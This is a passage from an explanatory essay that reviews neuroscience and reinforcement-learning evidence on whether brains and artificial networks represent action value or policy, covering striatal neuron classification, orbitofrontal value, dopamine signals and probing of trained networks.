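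The result counts against Q-learning as a model of these choices, but it gives little support to policy gradients, since one part of CATIE is an average of past payoffs. Another entry, RaCaS, reacted to each participant's choices. It gave rewards on the target side at slowly lengthening intervals and suspended this pattern when the participant switched sides. *Behind RaCaS* reports that people chose the target side 69.8 percent of the time, more than with any other entry. The design came from a hunch that people are drawn to regularities, not from a fitted model of learning, which is in tension with the claim that quantitative models steer best. RaCaS's success also suggests that people were looking for patterns in the timing of rewards, which neither simple Q-learning nor simple REINFORCE can represent when the state is the same on every trial. A more direct test of this dispute would be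 to optimise one schedule for a value learner and another for a policy learner, both fitted to the same people, and see which schedule shifts new participants' choices more.

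## Testing for value in neural activity

Learners that make the same choices can store different things, so researchers have also looked for value in the brain. If an animal compares action values when it chooses, some of its neurons should represent those values. Much of this research has focused on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions and receives dense dopamine input.

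### Correlating activity with fitted values

Nobody can observe an animal's action values directly. The usual method is to fit a Q-learner to the animal's choices and use it to calculate two action values, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, for every trial. The researcher then counts the spikes (electrical pulses) that a neuron fires on each trial and fits

$$\text{spikes}_t = c + b_1 Q_1(t) + b_2 Q_2(t) + \text{noise}.$$

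If only one of the coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$ differs significantly from zero, the neuron counts as an action-value neuron. If both do, the neuron counts as a state-value neuron when the coefficients have the same sign and as a policy neuron when they have opposite signs. Using methods like this, several prominent studies classified 10 to 40 percent of striatal neurons as action-value neurons.

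In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein tried the method on simulated neurons, whose function they knew. A simulated Q-learner made about 170 choices between two actions, whose reward probabilities changed from block to block. The method correctly identified 42 percent of the neurons whose firing rates followed one of the action values, with random noise in the spikes. They then simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task. The method classified 42 percent of these as action-value neurons too.

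### Neurons that drift

With a 5 percent significance threshold and two coefficients, about 10 percent of unrelated neurons should pass by chance. The rest of the false positives arise because the method treats every trial as independent evidence. Action values change slowly because the animal learns gradually, and a drifting neuron's firing rate also changes slowly. If both happen to rise over the first half of a session, dozens of trials will reflect the same coincidence. Longer sessions don't help, because the test also treats each added trial as independent and so requires a smaller effect for significance. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks, the share of false value neurons did not fall.

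Real neurons drift enough for this to matter. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired action values from their simulated learner with recordings from the motor cortex of a monkey and the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. In this test, 36 percent of the motor neurons and 23 percent of the auditory neurons were classified as action-value neurons.

Their first remedy is a permutation test, which compares a neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and from many others. A genuine value neuron should fit its own session unusually well. The test classified about 10 percent of the drifting neurons as value neurons, which is the rate expected by chance, but it also found only 29 percent of the genuine ones. They then applied it to earlier recordings from rats' basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. At a stricter threshold of 1 percent, the standard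 method had classified 32 percent of these neurons as action-value neurons. The permutation test classified 3.6 percent as such, compared with about 2 percent expected by chance.

### Policy neurons that look like value neurons

The second problem, which would remain even if neurons never drifted, is that the usual method can mistake policy neurons for action-value neurons. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a REINFORCE learner that stores a single preference, which moves towards the action just taken if that action is rewarded and away from it if not. They gave this learner policy neurons, whose firing followed its probability of choosing action 1, then fitted a Q-learner to its choices and applied the usual method. The method classified 38 percent of the policy neurons as action-value neurons and only 14 percent as policy neurons.

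The reward probabilities in the simulation show why.

| Block | Action 1 | Action 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | +0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.4 |

Once the learner has settled, a policy neuron for action 1 fires more in blocks B and D, where action 1 is better. Across the four blocks, its firing correlates at 0.71 with the value of action 1 and at −0.71 with the value of action 2. Because spikes are noisy, often only one of these correlations is significant, and the method then treats the other as zero. Adding the animal's choice to the regression barely helps, since 36 percent of the policy neurons are still misclassified as action-value neurons.

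A better test can be based on the last two columns of the table. The sum and the difference are uncorrelated if the two reward probabilities vary equally. A policy neuron follows only the difference and a state-value neuron only the sum, whereas an action-value neuron should follow both. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein therefore propose marking the four conditions with different cues, randomly mixing them across trials, and comparing late activity with the true reward probabilities instead of fitted values. The random order removes the problem of drift. In simulations, 32 percent of action-value neurons passed this test, compared with 5 percent of policy neurons and 0.2 percent of drifting neurons.

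The design still can't rule out an actor-critic. A critic's state value would settle near 0.5 in A and D and near 0.9 in B and C, so it rises and falls with the sum. The firing of a neuron that combined this signal with the actor's policy in the right proportion would follow the value of action 1 exactly, although the agent never computed that value. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein acknowledge that no analysis can exclude every alternative.

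### A reply from eight brain areas

The main published reply is *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021), in which Shin, Jang and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 27 rats that had chosen between the two arms of a maze for water. The recordings covered eight brain areas, including three parts of the striatum.

Shin and colleagues used three tests besides the permutation test. One used artificial choice sessions generated by a learning model fitted to the same animal. The other two scrambled each neuron's activity over time while preserving its slow rhythms, so it drifted as much as the original but no longer lined up with the task. With all three, they found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. With the permutation test, they found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several areas,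 including parts of the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus.

They also argue that the permutation test may be too strict for experiments like theirs. The better arm switched about every 40 trials in every session, so the action values in any two sessions tended to rise and fall together or in opposition. A genuine value neuron would therefore also correlate with values from other sessions, and the test would reject it.

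This answers the first problem well, at least for these recordings. The answer to the second is weaker. Among neurons that responded to an action value, 6 to 25 percent, depending on the area, also responded to both the sum and the difference of the action values. Shin and colleagues conclude that most areas carry a mixture of action value, policy and state value. But these percentages come from neurons already selected for responding to an action value, so one can't compare them with the 5 percent of policy neurons that pass the stricter test by chance. An actor-critic brain would also contain a mixture of policy and state value.

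### Value in the orbitofrontal cortex

Action values are a concept from reinforcement learning. Economic value is the worth of a good on a scale shared by all goods, and researchers have looked for it mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes. Neurons there respond differently to offers of different worth, and their activity depends on several features of an offer at once.

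Electrical stimulation in monkeys provides more than correlational evidence. Two rhesus monkeys chose between varying amounts of two juices, and on some trials they received a weak current in the orbitofrontal cortex. The current shifted their choices towards the juice whose offers covered the wider range of values in that session. This shift would be expected if these neurons scale their responses to the range of offers. If one juice's offers range from 0 to 10 and the other's from 0 to 5, the same few extra spikes represent twice as much value for the first juice. A stronger current made choices more erratic and, when the juices appeared one after the other, biased the monkeys against the juice on offer during the stimulation.

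Studies that inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex in rodents have produced conflicting results. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that inactivating the lateral part made choices between juices more variable and caused erratic changes in how much the mice favoured one juice over another. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed activity in both the orbitofrontal cortex and a connected part of the striatum to make economic decisions. But Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, inactivated the medial part in rats and saw no change in their choices, as they had already found for the lateral part. The medial inactivation evidently worked, because it disrupted the same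 rats' performance in another task. Differences in the tasks or the exact areas inactivated may explain the conflict, but species can't explain all of it, since the studies in rats also conflict with each other.

Hayden and Niv object mainly to the claim that this area's activity is *value*, and less to the claim that the area affects choice. They cite a classic finding that some neurons respond weakly to an option when it is paired with a better one and strongly to the same option when it is paired with a worse one. These responses resemble a preference between the options on offer, whereas the value of a good should stay the same whatever accompanies it. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, found that when monkeys saw two options in turn, many neurons' responses to the second reflected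 the difference in value between them. That difference could result from comparing two values, but the values themselves would then have to come from somewhere else.

Recordings from people suggest that both kinds of signal may be present. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains reported how much they valued snacks. Activity at some orbitofrontal sites rose with the value of the current snack, while activity at others also depended on the value of earlier snacks. The stimulation experiment raises the same question as the classic finding. The experiment is good evidence that monkeys use a graded signal for each juice, but the signal's meaning changes with the range of offers, so it doesn't represent a fixed value for each juice.

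Another objection is that most experiments use few options. Firing rises with value in some orbitofrontal neurons, falls in others and has no relation to value in most. Hayden and Niv suggest that the neurons may encode which option is on offer. If there were three options and each neuron responded to them in a random order of strength, firing would rise with value in one neuron in six and fall with value in another one in six, so a third of the neurons would seem to encode value. With four options, the share would fall to one in twelve. The same objection applies to an experiment that decoded four juice amounts from orbitofrontal activity, because four identities would also be decodable.

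### The additivity test

Hayden and Niv propose a test that a code for identity should fail. A monkey learns that two pictures each signal 0.1 ml of juice and a third signals 0.2 ml. The experimenter then shows the first two pictures together for the first time. If the neurons encode value, they should respond to the pair much as they respond to the third picture. The evidence would be stronger if the response stayed the same after the experimenter changed the monkey's preference without changing the reward, for instance through mere exposure to a picture. When they proposed the test in 2021, they knew of no one who had carried it out.

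The pair and the third picture predict the same total amount of juice, so their value should be equal even if the second 0.1 ml is worth less to the monkey than the first. This makes the comparison a fairly demanding test of identity coding, and it doesn't require firing to double when the juice doubles or depend on a particular utility curve.

Passing the test would still leave the main question open, because a neuron that encoded the expected volume of liquid would pass without placing juice and food on a common scale. To test for a common currency, the experimenter would have to compare a combination of goods, such as a little juice and a little food, with an amount of juice that the monkey finds equally attractive. A neuron that encoded expected return would also pass, since both offers lead to the same reward. The second part of the test may be impossible to interpret. If activity changed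 along with the monkey's preference, a defender of value could reply that the value had changed too. Hayden and Niv themselves call this a "relativity problem", because researchers have no measure of value independent of preference.

### What dopamine responses measure

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. The standard interpretation is that they signal the temporal-difference error, which Q-learning uses to correct action values and an actor-critic uses to train both its critic and its policy. So even if their firing matched this error perfectly, it would be evidence that the brain predicts reward, but not that the brain compares action values when it chooses an action.

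Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, asked what scale the brain uses to measure these surprises. They first had two monkeys choose between gambles for juice and guaranteed amounts of it. On one day, one monkey valued a 50:50 gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 ml as much as a guaranteed 0.76 ml, so 0.76 ml lies halfway between those two amounts on that monkey's utility scale. They split each interval again in the same way to build a full utility curve, which then predicted choices involving 12 new gambles. The curve was steeper in the middle than at either end.

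They then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received the outcomes of three gambles without having to choose. In each gamble, the larger amount was 0.15 ml above the average. The last column gives the size of the response relative to baseline activity.

| Gamble | Average | Surprise at larger amount | Utility curve | Dopamine response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.25 ml | +0.15 ml | shallow | 0.7 |
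| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.65 ml | +0.15 ml | steep | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 1.05 ml | +0.15 ml | shallow | 0.6 |

So the neurons responded to the difference between actual and expected reward as measured in utility, not in millilitres. When outcomes were worse than expected, the relation was not significant across the population, perhaps because dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest and cannot slow down much further.

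This is some of the best evidence that the brain has a graded, subjective scale for reward, and it links that scale to choices the monkeys made in a separate task. But the evidence is about the reward $R$ rather than the expected return, and a policy-gradient learner could take the same subjective reward as its input. Since all the gambles gave the same kind of juice, the experiment also doesn't test whether the brain uses the same scale for different goods.

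Some dopamine responses don't concern reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in the striatum of rats that heard neutral cues in fixed pairs, with B always following A and D always following C. The rats received no food and had no task. At first, dopamine rose at every cue. Over repeated trials, the responses to the predictable cues, B and D, fell faster than those to A and C. When the researchers reversed the order in a second group of five rats, so that B and D came first, the responses to B and D returned immediately. This rules out the possibility that the rats had just got used to those sounds. Researchers who find an error signal in dopamine therefore can't assume that the error is about value.

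The same experiment also contains evidence *for* value. Costa and colleagues next paired B with food and then played A alone. The rats went to the food port more during A than during C, and dopamine in one part of the striatum also reflected A's inferred value. Neither A nor C had ever come with food, so a table of past returns or a plain REINFORCE learner would not produce these results. When the researchers inactivated the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, the rats no longer favoured A over C but still distinguished B from D. This region may therefore matter most when an animal must infer a value it hasn't learned directly.

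### Dopamine as a learning rate

Coddington, Lindo and Dudman challenge the standard interpretation more directly in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*. They trained nine thirsty mice that were new to the task. A drop of sweetened water arrived 1.5 seconds after the start of a tone, whatever the mouse did. Over hundreds of trials, the mice learned to collect the water faster, partly by starting to lick before it came.

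They fitted a value learner and a REINFORCE-type policy learner with the same number of free parameters to this early licking, and the policy learner fitted better by about 253 units of log-likelihood on average. However, the value learner learned from the reward, which came on almost every trial regardless of behaviour, whereas the policy learner learned from how quickly the mouse collected it. Some of the policy learner's advantage may therefore come from a more informative measure of success rather than from learning a policy.

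The researchers then built a more detailed model in which a small neural network controls licking. Its main learning rule is

$$\Delta W = \beta \cdot \eta \cdot e \cdot (P - \bar{P}).$$

$W$ is the strength of a connection, $\eta$ a basic learning rate and $e$ an eligibility trace. $P$ measures performance on the current trial, and $\bar{P}$ is a running average of $P$. Performance is better the sooner the mouse collects the water relative to what the network had prepared for. The bracketed term determines whether the network repeats or reverses what it just did. The factor $\beta$, which represents dopamine, is always positive and only determines the size of the change. On the standard interpretation, the bracketed term would represent dopamine instead.

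To tell these roles apart, Coddington and colleagues artificially raised dopamine at the moment of reward. They did this only on trials with early licking in one group of mice, and only on trials without it in another. If dopamine reinforces whatever the animal has just done, stimulation after early licking should increase early licking. The learning-rate model predicts a decrease. A mouse that already licks early collects the water almost as fast as it can, so when its performance differs from its average it is usually worse, and learning more from those trials should weaken the habit. A mouse that hasn't licked early is more likely to do better than its average, so learning more from those trials should make it lick early more often. The results matched the learning-rate model in both groups, of five and six mice.

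The effect depended on the strength of the stimulation. In these groups, stimulation only about doubled the natural dopamine response to reward. When the researchers gave four other mice much larger and longer stimulation after early licking, early licking increased, as if dopamine had become an error signal. In a separate experiment that paired a flash of light with stimulation, the light came to trigger a dopamine response only in mice that received strong stimulation, about five times the size of a reward response. Coddington and colleagues note that strong stimulation is common in the field, so earlier demonstrations that dopamine teaches value may not reflect its normal role.

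Dopamine also looked like a reward prediction error in some respects, because the responses to expected and unexpected water diverged as the mice learned. The model reproduced this divergence without computing a reward prediction error, by adding signals related to action and sensation. This is another example of the policy-neuron problem, in which a signal can correlate with one quantity because it carries another.

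The result is strong evidence against one way value might enter this kind of learning, though it comes from a single task and small groups. Expectation still plays a part in learning, because the bracket compares performance with a running average. Fox and Loewenstein could therefore say that the model estimates value but that dopamine doesn't carry the estimate. However, $P$ scores a single lick-and-collect episode, the average serves as a baseline, and nothing in the model assigns a value to each possible action.

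### A teaching signal without value

In another part of the striatum, dopamine seems to carry an error unrelated to reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to one port after mostly low tones and to another after mostly high tones. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site, but barely responded to the outcome.

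The researchers call this signal an *action prediction error*, the difference between the action a mouse takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. Several findings support this interpretation. The signal shrank as the mice learned and their choices became predictable, and it was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. It grew when white noise replaced a familiar sound and the mouse made a familiar movement. It did not change when the reward was larger or smaller than usual. Dopamine in the ventral striatum, further forward in the brain, behaved more like a reward prediction error in these tests.

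The signal also affected learning. When Greenstreet and colleagues triggered dopamine release in the tail as mice made their choices, the mice gradually became more likely to make the same choice after the same sound. The stimulation did not bias the choice on the trial itself. Mice with damage to this region, or without its dopamine supply, learned more slowly and reached lower performance.

A short calculation shows why such a signal can't teach a mouse where the reward is. Let $h$ be the strength with which a sound predicts Left. After the mouse goes Left, the error is $1-h$ and $h$ rises by $\alpha(1-h)$. After it goes Right, $h$ falls by $\alpha h$. If $h$ alone determines how often the mouse goes Left, the average change is

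$$h \cdot \alpha(1-h) - (1-h) \cdot \alpha h = 0.$$

The two terms cancel for the same reason that a baseline leaves the policy gradient unchanged. $1-h$ is the eligibility that REINFORCE computes for a chosen action before multiplying it by the return. Without that multiplication, the update does not by itself favor rewarded actions. But if another system makes the mouse go Left 80 percent of the time after the sound, $h$ moves towards 0.8 and stores what the other system has learned.

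Greenstreet and colleagues found the same in a fuller simulation. A controller trained only on action prediction errors never learned the task, but an actor-critic trained on reward prediction errors did. The two together learned faster than the actor-critic alone, and when the researchers let the actor's weights fade as reward became predictable, the value-free controller gradually took over. The mice showed a similar pattern. Inactivating neurons in the tail had little effect on choices early in training but a consistent effect once the mice were right more than about 65 percent of the time.

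The tail of the striatum also responded to threats in the same mice, so action prediction error can't fully explain its dopamine signals. The experiment still provides part of the evidence Bennett, Niv and Langdon wanted, by showing a learning signal without value and trained behaviour that depends on a system using it. It also shows the limits of their view, because in the model another controller has to find the rewarded action first. That controller uses value, but only in a critic that trains it, and neither controller compares action values when it chooses.

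### Looking for value in artificial networks

Researchers can look for value in a trained network in the same way, with the advantage that they know how it learned. *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration* (Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of mice and simulated agents trained on the same task. The mice used a joystick to steer an object to the centre of a small arena and then received water. The researchers trained more than a thousand versions of the agent with A2C, an actor-critic method. Those that did the task well tended to have many units whose activity followed state value and many whose activity followed the policy.

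In the mouse cortex, the evidence was weaker for value than for policy. Of 5,273 neurons that responded to the object's position, 22.9 percent followed state value, against 17.9 percent expected by chance. Of 2,090 neurons that responded to both position and movement, 17.4 percent followed the policy, against 5.6 percent expected by chance. Both kinds of neuron were most common in the posterior parietal cortex, which combines sensory information with planned movement.

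State value in this task depends mainly on how long the object will take to reach the centre, so a neuron that signals closeness to the centre would count as a value neuron. Suhaimi and colleagues partly addressed this by making the reward larger on one side of the arena than on the other. In both agents and mice, neurons' preferred positions were then split more unevenly between those two sides than between two control sides, which position alone would not explain. However, the resemblance between mouse and agent is weak evidence on whether a policy learner needs value, because designers train an A2C network to output state values. The study lacks a comparison with a network that learned the same task by plain REINFORCE.

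Even that comparison could mislead. In the toy problem under the half-and-half policy, the states S and B have values of 1.4 and 2. A straight line can pass through any two points, so a linear probe could read both values from any network whose activity differs between S and B, including an untrained one. The researcher would have supplied those values when training the probe. A linear probe is more constrained when there are more states, but a flexible probe could still compute value from whatever the network represents about the agent's situation. This is a version of Hayden and Niv's objection about identity.

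One solution is to test the probe where identity doesn't help it predict the return. Suppose the researcher trains networks on many versions of the toy problem, includes the reward for Up in the input, and fits the probe only to versions in which that reward is between 0 and 4. If the probe still predicts the return correctly when the reward is 8, the network probably represents something close to value, or at least quantities from which a linear function can compute it. An untrained network with the same input is the control. The researcher can also measure the true expected return by running the policy many times from each state, which is impossible with an animal, and can freeze the network so that it doesn't change during the measurements.

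Luo, Pan and colleagues estimated returns in this way for one of the language-model tasks described earlier. Their attempts to steer the models suggest that the activity a probe uses to predict return may not drive the choice. The same may be true of neurons, since the rats without a medial orbitofrontal cortex still chose normally.
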